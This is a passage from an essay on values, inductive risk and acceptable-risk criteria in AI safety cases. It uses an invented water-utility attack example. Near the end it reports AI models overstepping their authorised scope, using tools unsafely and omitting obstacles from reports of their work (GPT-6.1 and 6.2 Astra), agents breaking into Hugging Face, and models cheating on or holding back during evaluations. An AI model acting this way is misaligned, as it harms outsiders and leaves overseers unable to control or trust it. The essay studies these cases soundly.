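Biddle's objection to Jeffrey is about the numbers that go into Bayes' theorem, such as the 10% and the 40%. Jeffrey's method keeps contextual factors out of the result only if scientists can choose every number without relying on those factors, or if later evidence removes their influence. Biddle doubts that scientists can always choose the numbers this way, and he thinks later evidence takes too long to remove the influence.

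For subjectivists, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and starting probabilities need only be consistent with one another. An assessor could therefore start at 40% because of a hangover, a worry Biddle takes from Wesley Salmon. Salmon wanted objective criteria. A hypothesis should start with a higher probability if serious scientists in the field proposed it, if it fits accepted theory, and if it is simple or resembles hypotheses that have worked before. Biddle replies that scientists in a dispute often call their opponents cranks merely for weighing the evidence differently, and that a young scientist has no record to go by. Salmon admitted that his criteria would not give exact numbers.

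Both schools rely on evidence to correct a poor starting probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the probability of a false hypothesis will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. This helps little when somebody has to decide before the evidence has accumulated. In Biddle's idealised version of the dioxin dispute, half the toxicologists give the threshold model a probability of 75% and the other half give it 25%, though they all have the same evidence.

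Sometimes the missing evidence is easy to get. With a 5% threshold, one more independent team that found nothing would lower the second assessor's figure to about 2.6%, and both assessors would then make the same recommendation. Thousands more trials by the first team would not bring them into agreement, because those trials would not address the shared fault. New evidence reduces the influence of the starting figures only if it can correct them.

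Biddle concedes here, as he does to Mitchell, that whatever influences the starting figures need not be a value. If the second assessor's 40% came from one memorable incident in an earlier job, the assessor would not have imposed a view about the launch on the board.

The board can ask where the figure came from. Suppose that 6 of the last 40 comparable models turned out to have the ability. The 300 failures would lower that starting probability of 15% to about 3.4%, which is below the threshold. The assessors might then disagree about which models are comparable, and a company keen to launch would favour a selection that gives a lower probability. Still, basing the figure on a list of 40 models lets outsiders examine it, which they couldn't do if it were a hunch.

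### Dressel's perfect scientist

Dressel asks whether the argument from inductive risk applies even to an assessor free of the fatigue and deadline pressure that can affect real ones. He imagines an agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts the advancement of science above other aims. This agent has to make the smaller decisions in a study, such as whether to use a particular computer model, as well as reach a final conclusion.

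Let p be the probability that using the computer model leads to true results. There are four possible outcomes. If the agent uses it, the result is a truth or an error. If the agent does not, the result is a missed truth or an averted error. Each has further consequences, some for science and some for the rest of the world. The agent should use the computer model if p is above

t = (averted error − error) / [(averted error − error) + (truth − missed truth)],

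where each term stands for the expected value of that outcome. For the claim that the AI model cannot take over the pumps, the first difference is R and the second is W, if only the consequences for the public and the company count. The threshold is then R/(R + W). At 19:1 it is 95%, which is the board's 5% threshold seen from the other side.

Dressel adds a weight for how much the consequences for science count relative to all other consequences. If the agent gives science the whole weight, moral values never enter the calculation of t, so he concludes that the perfect scientist is not forced to use them. Dressel grants that moral values could be hidden in p, since an estimate of climate "impacts" depends on what people think is worth protecting. But he argues that once somebody has settled what counts as an impact, estimating its probability requires no further value judgement.

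He does think that the agent should sometimes use moral values. If two methods are equally good for science, choosing between them by rolling a die would waste a chance to do some good. Such ties may be more common than they seem, because evidence often supports only a range for p, such as 0.3 to 0.4. But if one method is clearly better for science, the perfect scientist has to choose it. Breaking a tie with moral values doesn't change the agent's estimate of p, so it isn't wishful thinking.

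A safety case assessor's position is different because the company or regulator hired them to inform a decision, so "science comes first" is a weak reason for them to ignore the consequences. But they can often avoid breaking a tie by giving the board the whole range. This is harder when the assessor makes a decision that a reader can't undo, such as discarding a batch of doubtful runs before calculating anything. The assessor can then do the calculation both ways, as METR did with the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. If there is no time for that, Dressel's argument gives the assessor a reason to consider who might get hurt.

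### Formal risk assessment and the choices it leaves

MacGillivray thinks that philosophers in this debate are wrong to describe risk assessment as testing a hypothesis, which the scientist then accepts or rejects. In practice, he argues, risk assessors estimate what could happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. These estimates then go into a formal decision analysis, where the values are explicit. He thinks the analysis and interpretation of evidence should aim only to describe the world accurately, but he accepts that people need values elsewhere in the process, to decide which risks to study and how to judge the consequences.

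Critics of Jeffrey reply that scientists must make many decisions before they have any probability to report. MacGillivray answers that scientists can often make these decisions in several ways, using more than one model and varying uncertain numbers to see how much the result changes. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* takes a similar position, arguing that philosophers such as Douglas have not refuted Jeffrey's objection.

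For the water utility, the assessors could vary the chance that the trials would miss a real ability:

| Chance that the trials miss a real ability | Result, starting from 10% | Result, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 25% |

A board with a 5% threshold that finds the 40% figure convincing should refuse release for every chance of a miss in the table. If it finds the 10% figure convincing instead, it should release the model unless the trials were about as likely to miss the ability as to find it. In both cases, the board can decide without any assessor having to judge how bad an attack would be.

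Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to MacGillivray in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*. They admit that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but they think the problem is broader than testing hypotheses. MacGillivray wants predictions to be both informative and reliable, and these aims conflict. To be more informative, an analyst has to say more and hedge less, which raises the risk of error. They argue that no formal method determines the right balance.

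In the table, for example, somebody decided to stop at 0.5. If the table had gone up to 0.9, the first assessor's result would have reached 9.1%, and the board might have been much less willing to release the model. If it had gone from 0 to 1, it would have been certain to include the truth, but the board would have learned almost nothing from it. Hicks and colleagues raise the same issue about using several models, since someone has to choose which models and how many. Analysts also have to decide which data count as evidence, and they make a further simplifying assumption if their decision analysis puts human health and economic output on one scale. Each of these choices lowers the risk of one kind of mistake and raises the risk of another.

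They seem right that formal methods leave such choices open, but some of these choices matter much more than others. In the invented example, moving the top of the range from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the highest result in the first column from 5.3% to 6.3%. That change matters much less than an assessor's writing "cannot", and the board can see the range and ask for a wider one. Leaving a kind of failure out of the analysis is worse, because no row in the table would show the omission.

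MacGillivray also notes that regulators often take these choices away from individual analysts. Official rules may specify the significance level, how to weigh different kinds of evidence, or the model for estimating the effects of a dose. He accepts that this moves the duty to consider the consequences of error to the institutions that write the rules, which he thinks are better placed to do it because they have more time, expertise and authority. No such settled rules exist for testing whether an AI model can attack a water utility, so for now assessors still make many of these choices themselves.

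### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case may contain dozens of claims like the one about the pumps, and the board wants to know how confident to be in the conclusion they jointly support. That depends on how the doubts about the claims are related, as well as on how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the doubts all come from one worry, such as that the model was holding back during testing, the chance could be as high as 95%.

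Researchers have proposed many ways of doing such calculations. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had usually shown only that their method gave a plausible answer in one illustrative example. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible ones, and concluded that the methods needed much more testing before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

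*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reached a similar view when it examined an argument that an AI model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. It found that confidence in the argument was hard to quantify, but that trying to do so helped improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, it had language models play a panel of experts who revise their figures over several rounds. This may make the estimates more consistent, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy if the models share the same blind spots, as 300 trials with the same prompts do.

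This makes a single probability for an entire safety case look doubtful, and a board that applied a 5% threshold to it would be relying on it too heavily. An assessor can still report a probability for a single claim if they can explain where it came from.

### What "conservative" assumes

When safety engineers do not trust anyone's starting figures for Bayes' theorem, they can use conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and others developed for safety-critical software. Assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can defend. The method then applies Bayes' theorem to the complete set of prior beliefs that fits this statement and is worst for the claim.

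Suppose an assessor of the water utility trials will say only that they were 60% sure beforehand that the model's success rate, in the tested conditions, was at most 0.1%. The claim is that the rate is at most 1%. To make the claim look as doubtful as possible, the method puts the whole 60% at exactly 0.1% and the other 40% just above 1%, where 300 failures do least to rule it out. The probability of the claim after the trials is then

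(0.6 × 0.999³⁰⁰) / (0.6 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.4 × 0.99³⁰⁰),

or about 96%. If the assessor had spread the 40% evenly over all the higher rates, the answer would have been above 99.9%. The method gives up some apparent confidence so that the assessor does not have to invent the rest of the prior. It does nothing about a fault that all the trials share, because it still concerns only the tested conditions.

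Declining to state beliefs that one does not have is good epistemic practice and requires no view about water supplies. Choosing the worst of the remaining possibilities does require a value judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as worst. The method guards against calling a dangerous system safe, which is usually the error that safety engineers want to avoid. But guarding against that error rather than against calling a safe system dangerous favours the people whom an attack would hurt over those who would lose by a delay. A water company that wants the model to find flaws in its network before attackers do might think it more cautious to assume that the model is harmless and that every month of delay leaves the pumps exposed.

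Jeffrey had noticed something similar in the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's minimax rule needs no starting probabilities. Under this rule, people choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss, over all the possible states of the world, is smallest. In the invented example, suppose a wrong refusal is a loss of 1 and a wrong release is a loss of 4. If the board releases the model whenever one team finds nothing, its expected loss is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, if the model has the ability, and zero if it does not. If the board always refuses, it loses 1 whenever the model is harmless. The greatest expected loss is 0.8 under the first procedure and 1 under the second, so the first is better by the minimax rule.

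If a wrong release carries a loss of 19, the first procedure could have an expected loss of 3.8, and the rule favours refusing whatever the trials show. The two assessors no longer disagree, because the rule doesn't use their 10% and 40%. But the answer now depends heavily on the losses. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, following his rule amounts to reasoning from the least favourable starting probabilities, which depend on what the person stands to lose. Jeffrey objected that this treats the world as if it were sensitive to human likes and dislikes. An assessor who chooses starting probabilities this way lets a value judgement determine what looks like a belief about the model.

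A "conservative" figure can therefore undo the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted, because the board may count the consequences a second time when it applies its threshold. The assessor could prevent this by giving both the cautious figure and their best estimate, and explaining the assumption behind each. Jeffrey granted that people would sometimes do well to act with the greatest possible caution, but complained that nobody had explained when. An assessor who knows only about the model and the trials is poorly placed to judge when such caution is warranted.

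## Deciding what risk is acceptable

Even if both assessors agreed on 2.2%, the board could not tell from that figure alone whether the model is safe enough to release. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes assurance cases, which include safety cases, as a way to communicate confidence that a system will be "acceptably safe". No test can establish what is acceptable, so an argument that a system is acceptably safe needs at least one premise about values. A safety case that ends in "safe enough" therefore can't be value-free as a whole, even if the assessors handle its evidence perfectly.

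The standard solution is to make the top claim conditional, so that assessors argue only that the risk is below some level T, and somebody else sets and defends T. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, T is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. If the chance that the model has the ability is 2.2%, the release meets this criterion only if a model with the ability would have less than about a 1 in 220,000 chance per year of causing such an event. If it is 11.8%, the yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million. Assessors can argue about whether these conditions hold without asking whether one in ten million is the right number.

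The repair works best if T is set before the results come in, because a board that already knows the estimate can choose a T just above it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly puts setting criteria in the first stage of risk management, before risk analysis. Besides choosing a number, whoever sets T has to specify whose risk it limits, over what period, and how to compare different kinds of harm.

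### Harm to whom, and over what period

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. These thresholds limit the risk to each person who lives near a plant. If a public AI model exposed 60 million people to a 1 in a million chance of death every year, about 60 of them would die each year, even though no individual's risk would exceed the lower threshold. Anyone who finds those deaths unacceptable would also need a limit on total harm.

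A limit on total harm can hide who suffers it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety engineers, discusses self-driving cars that might lower the overall risk on the roads, benefiting their passengers, while putting more of it on cyclists and pedestrians. The sensors of the time detected these two groups less well than human drivers did. Such cars could meet a criterion based on total deaths but might not meet one that limited the risk to each group. Koessler and colleagues give an example of group-specific limits from the American oil and gas industry, where facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

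The period a criterion covers also affects how strict it is. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For an AI model, nobody has settled whether to measure risk per year, per user or per task. The criterion in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers one system for one year. If a hundred systems were in use and each only just met it, the combined chance of a disaster would be about one in 100,000 per year.

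Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. The working group points out that people may measure a risk in deaths and a benefit in money or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it finds comparisons clearest when both are in the same unit. Its example is an early estimate by the American road safety agency that airbags had saved 4,000 people and killed 60 in crashes they would otherwise have survived. But subtracting 60 from 4,000 assumes that killing someone with a safety device is no worse than failing to save someone. Most people would probably accept that assumption for airbags, since any driver might be among the 4,000 or the 60.

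Whether a risk is acceptable is less obvious when it passes to other people. Some small Scottish airports have lights that staff can switch on remotely so that medical flights can land when the airport is closed. This saves several lives a year, but certain faults could cause a crash. The operators have approval because they expect to save more lives than they lose, even though the crew take on a risk for the patient's sake.

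Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which recommends treatments for the National Health Service, combines length and quality of life into a common unit, the "quality-adjusted life year". This lets it compare a drug that causes numbness with one that causes hair loss. Clinical trials can show how often each side effect occurs, but not how much extra life would make up for it.

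### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety practice sets two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and the activity should stop until somebody reduces the risk. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the people responsible have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must adopt every further safety measure unless the money, time and effort it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so they must still adopt a measure that costs slightly more than its benefit is worth.

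Somebody has to put a price on preventing a death to make that comparison in money. Suppose the water utility in the example serves a city of 200,000 people, and the developer could add a filter to block requests about industrial control systems. All the figures here are invented, including the value of preventing a death.

| Input | Figure | Estimate or value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the ability | 2.2% | Estimate |
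| Chance per year of a successful attack, if it does | 10% | Estimate |
| Deaths from an attack | 200 | Estimate |
| Share of attacks that the filter would stop | 75% | Estimate |
| Cost of the filter per year | £3 million | Estimate |
| Value of preventing one death | £2 million | Value judgement, though surveys can show what people would pay to reduce a small risk |
| Cost that counts as grossly disproportionate | Over 3 times the benefit, or over 10 times | Value judgement |

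Without the filter, the average number of deaths per year is 0.022 × 0.1 × 200, or 0.44. That is an annual risk of about 2 in a million for each resident, which falls between the two British nuclear limits, under which the developer would have to consider the filter. The filter would prevent 75% of the 0.44 deaths, or 0.33 a year, which is worth £0.66 million. It costs about 4.5 times as much. The developer may leave the filter out if "grossly disproportionate" means more than 3 times the benefit, but must add it if the term means more than 10 times.

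If the more worried assessor's estimate of 11.8% is right, the filter would prevent about 1.77 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £3.54 million. This is more than the filter costs, so the developer should add it under either rule, and the disagreement about values doesn't affect the decision.

The choice of limits can matter more than either. If the same utility served a million people and an attack still killed 200, each resident's risk would be 0.44 in a million by the first assessor's estimate. That is below the lower limit, so a regulator might never ask about the filter, even though the filter would prevent just as many deaths.

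The calculation also depends on the decision to count only deaths, a value judgement that is not listed in the table. A month without clean water would do a lot of harm even if nobody died.

### When a system misses its criterion

The working group treats ALARP as a special case of weighing risk against benefit. Its guidance is that if a system still misses its safety requirements after redesign, and the duty holder (the person or organisation legally accountable for safety) wants to go ahead anyway, the duty holder should write a "risk-benefit argument". This has to show that the extra risk is not excessive. It also has to show either that the risk is temporary and a later improvement will offset it, or that the risk is permanent but brings other benefits. The duty holder should also admit the weaknesses of its method of comparison, include counter-evidence, and say what would make it reconsider.

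This is more honest than stretching the evidence until the system seems to meet the requirement. However, the guidance also allows the duty holder to accept a risk for the sake of the benefit, even if analysis has found it "excessive", although it favours looking for alternatives. Exceeding T then requires a written explanation but doesn't prevent release. A board with a 5% threshold could release the model at 11.8% on the grounds that it would help engineers find flaws in water networks. That might be the right decision, but the company would be judging its own reasons for setting the criterion aside while standing to gain from the launch.

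Where no agreed criterion exists, the guidance leaves the choice of T to the risk owner, who must respect people's reasonable expectation of freedom from harm. The working group takes this idea from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. The comparison is awkward for public AI models because a city's residents cannot opt out of an attack on their water the way a patient can refuse to join a trial.

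In *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015) hold that engineers have a duty to address ethical issues in safety work, including when they trade safety against cost or advise on novel technology. They also warn that the limits of a contract may not match the limits of ethical responsibility. On this view, an assessor contracted only to show that the risk is below T must still consider whether T is acceptable, and would have to speak up if T left out the risk to everyone outside the city.

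An assessor can object to T and still keep values out of the estimate, because the objection doesn't change the 2.2%. But the duty to object is incompatible with a very strict separation of roles, in which assessors never comment on values.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly state their criteria in terms of what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues call such a criterion a capability threshold, and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is an example. They contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a few percentage points. In 2024, they found that companies had set capability thresholds but apparently no clear risk thresholds, and that it was uncertain whether the capability thresholds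 kept risk to an acceptable level.

They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. In the invented example, suppose a regulator will accept an average of at most 0.5 deaths a year from attacks on water utilities that use the model. Forecasters expect ten serious attempts a year and 50 deaths from each success. At most 0.5/(10 × 50), or 0.1%, of attempts can therefore succeed. The 300 failed trials gave a 95% upper bound of about 1%, which is not low enough. About 3,000 trials without a success would be enough if the tests resembled real attacks. The developer could instead add safeguards that stopped nine in ten attempts, which would raise the permitted success rate for the remaining attempts to 1%.

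The limit of 0.5 deaths is a value judgement, while the ten attempts and the 50 deaths are estimates. If the developer's policy states only that the model must succeed in less than 0.1% of attempts, that threshold looks purely technical. Readers cannot tell that it should fall to 0.01% if forecasters come to expect a hundred attempts a year.

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They think a risk threshold can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but may also give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to protect the evidence assessment by moving the value judgement into the threshold T. A company that can't change T has more to gain from lowering its risk estimate, so commercial values could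 still influence the evidence assessment.

Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to decide how far benefits can make up for harms, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. The type of criterion also reflects an ethical view, which Koessler and colleagues say people rarely make explicit. A risk threshold suits people who care most about total harm and benefit, while someone who puts individual rights first might ask whether those at risk have consented.

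Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026 and still found many open problems. They sort these into a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to carry out agreed practices. Most risk management standards for AI predate frontier models and cover narrower systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Without such a list, nobody could defend a figure like the ten attempts a year.

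The general standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Under this definition, a company could list a delayed launch as a risk alongside an attack on the water supply. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because it puts protecting people first. That choice is reasonable for a safety case, but it is itself a value judgement.

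### Who should set the criteria

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", though they also encourage companies to start experimenting with their own. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, because the risks affect everyone. They point out that makers of food and medicines are not the sole judges of their products' safety. They want government, academia and civil society to help set thresholds that include safety margins for uncertainty.

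Others would leave more of this decision to the companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, said that AI companies should manage any safety risks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Opponents of a slowdown also fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Another argument for letting companies decide is that they know their models best and can revise a criterion faster than a legislature can.

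A developer may well be the best source for most of the estimates in the filter calculation, but its knowledge of the model gives it no special insight into the value of preventing a death or the highest acceptable ratio of a safety measure's cost to its benefit. The argument from knowledge therefore doesn't justify letting the developer set those two figures. A public authority could set them and take the estimates from the developer, subject to checks.

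Public authorities also have contextual values, and an authority worried about China may choose a lax T. But they are preferable because the public can hold them to account. The working group quotes a parliamentary exchange from 1977, when the British government restored the 70 mph speed limit on dual carriageways. An MP asked the transport secretary, Mr Rodgers, whether this would directly cause more deaths and injuries. Rodgers agreed that it would, and added, "It is dangerous in some respects, but that is life." Voters who disliked that trade-off could vote against his government, but they have no such power over the board of an AI company.

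The dispute has reached the courts, where Florida's attorney general asked for an order to stop OpenAI developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson took a softer position, saying government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards, which could still leave the company to choose the numbers.

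A company that waits for an authority to set the threshold is still deciding what risk is acceptable, because it applies a criterion whenever it releases some models and holds back others, even if it hasn't written that criterion down. DeepMind, for example, left society to set the threshold for severe harm but kept using Gemini 2.5 Pro in the meantime. Until a regulator sets T, a company should probably publish and defend a provisional threshold, so that outsiders can at least criticise it.

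### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's tests had found that the model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done during a task. The model could also continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. However, it had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete.

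Those are findings about the model's behaviour, and better tests could confirm or correct them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users. The tests could not determine where that bar should be. Jain acknowledged this in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, describing a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness when it "hits friction".

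Suppose that in every 1,000 tasks, one version of a model exceeds its scope once and gives up too early 100 times, while another exceeds its scope 4 times and gives up too early 40 times. Choosing the second version means accepting 3 more oversteps to avoid 60 early stops. It is the better choice only if an overstep is less than 20 times as bad as an early stop. Testers can measure all four rates, but whoever decides what risk is acceptable has to judge how bad an overstep is compared with an early stop.

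The two mistakes also tend to hurt different people. A customer suffers when a model gives up early, while an overstep can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that listened only to its customers would therefore probably tolerate too many oversteps. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests developers tell this later model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. This is a sensible way to soften the trade-off, though it leaves part of the decision to whoever writes the instructions.

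Jain also said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. ITPro points out that the incidents with rogue agents mostly came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, not from use by customers. A bar for public release would not have protected the people harmed in those incidents, so the criterion also needs to cover testing and use inside the company.

The evidence OpenAI needs depends on whether it requires a new model to be no riskier than the last one or sets an absolute limit on risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use too, but that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test scores may therefore be enough to show that a new model is no worse than the last one, but a poor guide to how often it will exceed its scope. However, requiring only that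 a new model be no worse than the last one assumes that the last model's risk was acceptable.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6, so it may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. Or OpenAI may have accepted a flaw in November that it had refused to accept in September, perhaps because other safeguards had improved. OpenAI says it held GPT-6.1 back because it needed more time to meet its safety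 standards, which implies that the standards did not change. Outsiders could check this only if they had both models' scores and a written statement of the standards.

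## Which values may enter, and whose

Even if values influence an assessor who accepts 300 failed trials as enough, it does not follow that they should. Intemann (2005), in *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, made this point against philosophers who thought that underdetermination had refuted the value-free ideal. Moral or political values may be able to fill the gap that evidence leaves, but that does not make them a legitimate reason for the conclusion, just as tiredness can sway an assessor without being a legitimate reason.

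Biddle answers that inquiry has to go on, because constantly suspending judgement would be highly impractical, as Elliott puts it in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*. If assessors can't exclude those values, they should acknowledge them. This is a reason to permit some values, but it doesn't establish whether concern for the water supply and concern for launch revenue are equally acceptable.

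In *For Values in Science*, Brown separates the question of whether science should be value-free from the question of how to manage values if it should not be. De Melo-Martín sees at least two good reasons to limit which values may enter science: some values distort the evidence, and some people impose their values on others. She does not think that keeping the public's trust or excluding values that people find objectionable are good reasons.

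Philosophers have proposed several rules for which values may enter the assessment, and whose, and these are easiest to compare on a single choice. Suppose the developer employs the more worried assessor, who puts the chance that the model can take over the pumps at 11.8% after the 300 failures. The assessor must say whether the trials are enough to conclude that it cannot. If the assessor counts everyone's losses, a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the chance would have to be below 5% and the trials are not enough. But suppose the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage from an attack, and would bear the whole cost of a delay. If the assessor counts only the developer's losses, the ratio is 1.9:1 and the threshold is 1/2.9, or about 34%, so the trials are enough.

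### Values that set the standard of evidence

Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to use a method because it would make primates suffer. In an indirect role, a value helps the scientist weigh the consequences of a mistake and so decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing projects and methods, but only indirect ones in interpreting evidence and assessing hypotheses. The assessor may therefore say that 300 trials are too few because an attack could leave a city without water, but not that the model must be harmless because it would do so much good. Weighing consequences can also lower the standard of evidence, and Douglas would often accept weaker evidence that a new drug works if the disease is usually fatal and has no treatment.

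Hudson (2022), in *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott*, argues that values in an indirect role can still end up working as evidence. He had earlier claimed that letting values into the assessment of evidence makes science more biased, where bias is a tendency to deviate from the truth. Douglas and Elliott replied that he had confused being biased with being value-laden, and that on Douglas's view values only set the amount of evidence needed. Hudson answers with a hypothetical case from Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte, in which a drug company has uncertain results about the side effects of a product it favours. The company sets the standard for proving side effects so high that its trials would not reveal them even if they were real. Its values affect only the standard, but as a result its conclusions leave out the evidence of harm.

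The invented example shows how far Hudson is right. If a second independent team found nothing, the assessor's figure would fall from 11.8% to about 2.6%, which meets the 5% threshold. Relaxing the threshold to 34% would produce the same verdict without the second team. A board that reads only "the model cannot do this" can't tell whether the company hired more testers or lowered its standard, so the value judgement affects the board's conclusion in the same way as new evidence.

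It has not done so for anyone who can see the probability, which is still 11.8%. The two also behave differently when new evidence arrives. One genuine success would raise the probability to 100%, above any threshold, whereas an assessor who treated the launch as a reason to believe in the model's safety might explain the success away. Douglas proposes this difference as a test. If new evidence never changes a scientist's mind, either the scientist cares enormously about one kind of mistake or values are playing a direct role. In either case, others have grounds not to rely on the scientist's views.

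Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, doubts that the test would catch many people. Waiting to see how someone responds to new evidence is often impractical, and a stubborn scientist can always say that a mistake would be especially terrible. He imagines a regulatory scientist who hates the chemical industry and chooses a model that tends to overestimate chemicals' harm. The scientist may not know whether the motive was to protect the public or to hurt the industry, but Douglas's rule allows only the first. The assessor might be just as unsure whether they accepted 300 trials because they feared delaying a useful model or because they wanted the launch. Douglas answers that no ideal for reasoning would let people read each other's minds, and that an ideal also guides one's own thinking.

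Hudson's second example comes from research on human origins. Elliott and David Willmes suggested that there might be reason to investigate C. Owen Lovejoy's hypothesis about males as providers less aggressively if it was likely to encourage attitudes that harm women. Hudson objects that anyone who stops taking a hypothesis seriously on such grounds "may as well have found evidence against it". This seems too strong, since people can still say that an uninvestigated hypothesis may be true. In a safety case, the burden of proof offers some protection. If the company decides not to investigate whether the model can attack the pumps, the claim that the model cannot attack them should count as unproven.

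The two sides also disagree about cases where values made science more accurate. Douglas and Elliott point to primatology and cardiology, where opposition to sexism helped researchers find mistaken assumptions. Hudson grants this but replies that values are not designed to lead to the truth, and that students who want to find the truth should study statistics instead. Brown calls this dogmatic. Both sides seem partly right, because concern for the public can be a good reason to recheck evidence even though it cannot show that the evidence is faulty.

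### Openness to criticism

Helen Longino focuses more on the community in which people work than on any one person's motives. Douglas lists her four requirements for the community as public forums for criticism, a presumption that participants have equal intellectual authority, responsiveness to criticism, and shared values.

Intemann recounts Longino's example of Gregory Pincus, who developed birth control pills and wanted to limit population growth. Carol Korenbrot, who examined his research, argued that this aim led him to emphasise the pill's possible benefits, such as preventing breast cancer, and to play down its risks to women. Colleagues who cared as much about women's health as about population would have been more likely to notice this, because people more easily see a questionable assumption when they do not share the value behind it.

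Under this rule, the developer could not decide by itself whether 300 trials are enough. It would have to publish the prompts, tools and scoring rule, take a water engineer's objection as seriously as one from its own head of research, and change its conclusion if it could not answer an objection. This would probably expose the weakness of using the same set-up in every trial.

Longino's norms might not settle what to do next. A critic could say that 300 trials are too few because an attack would be terrible, and the developer could say that they are enough because a delay would be terrible. Both can follow every norm and still disagree. Douglas objects that norms for communities do not tell the people in them what counts as a good argument. Intemann adds that if diversity makes criticism work, sexist values contribute to it as much as feminist ones do. She wants to be able to say that Pincus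 was wrong about how much the risks to women mattered. Longino's fourth requirement may help a little, since a community that agrees on protecting the public can criticise a member who ignores it. A community could also use her norms alongside Douglas's rule.

A larger problem for safety cases is that money can shape the evidence the community has available to discuss. Elliott describes what Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose methods already tend to give the results they want. Suppose one testing firm misses a real ability 20% of the time and another misses it 60% of the time. The second will clear a dangerous model three times as often. If developers keep rehiring whoever cleared their last model, the second firm will get a growing share of the work. This can happen even if neither firm distorts a result and both answer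 every criticism honestly.

### The purpose of the inquiry

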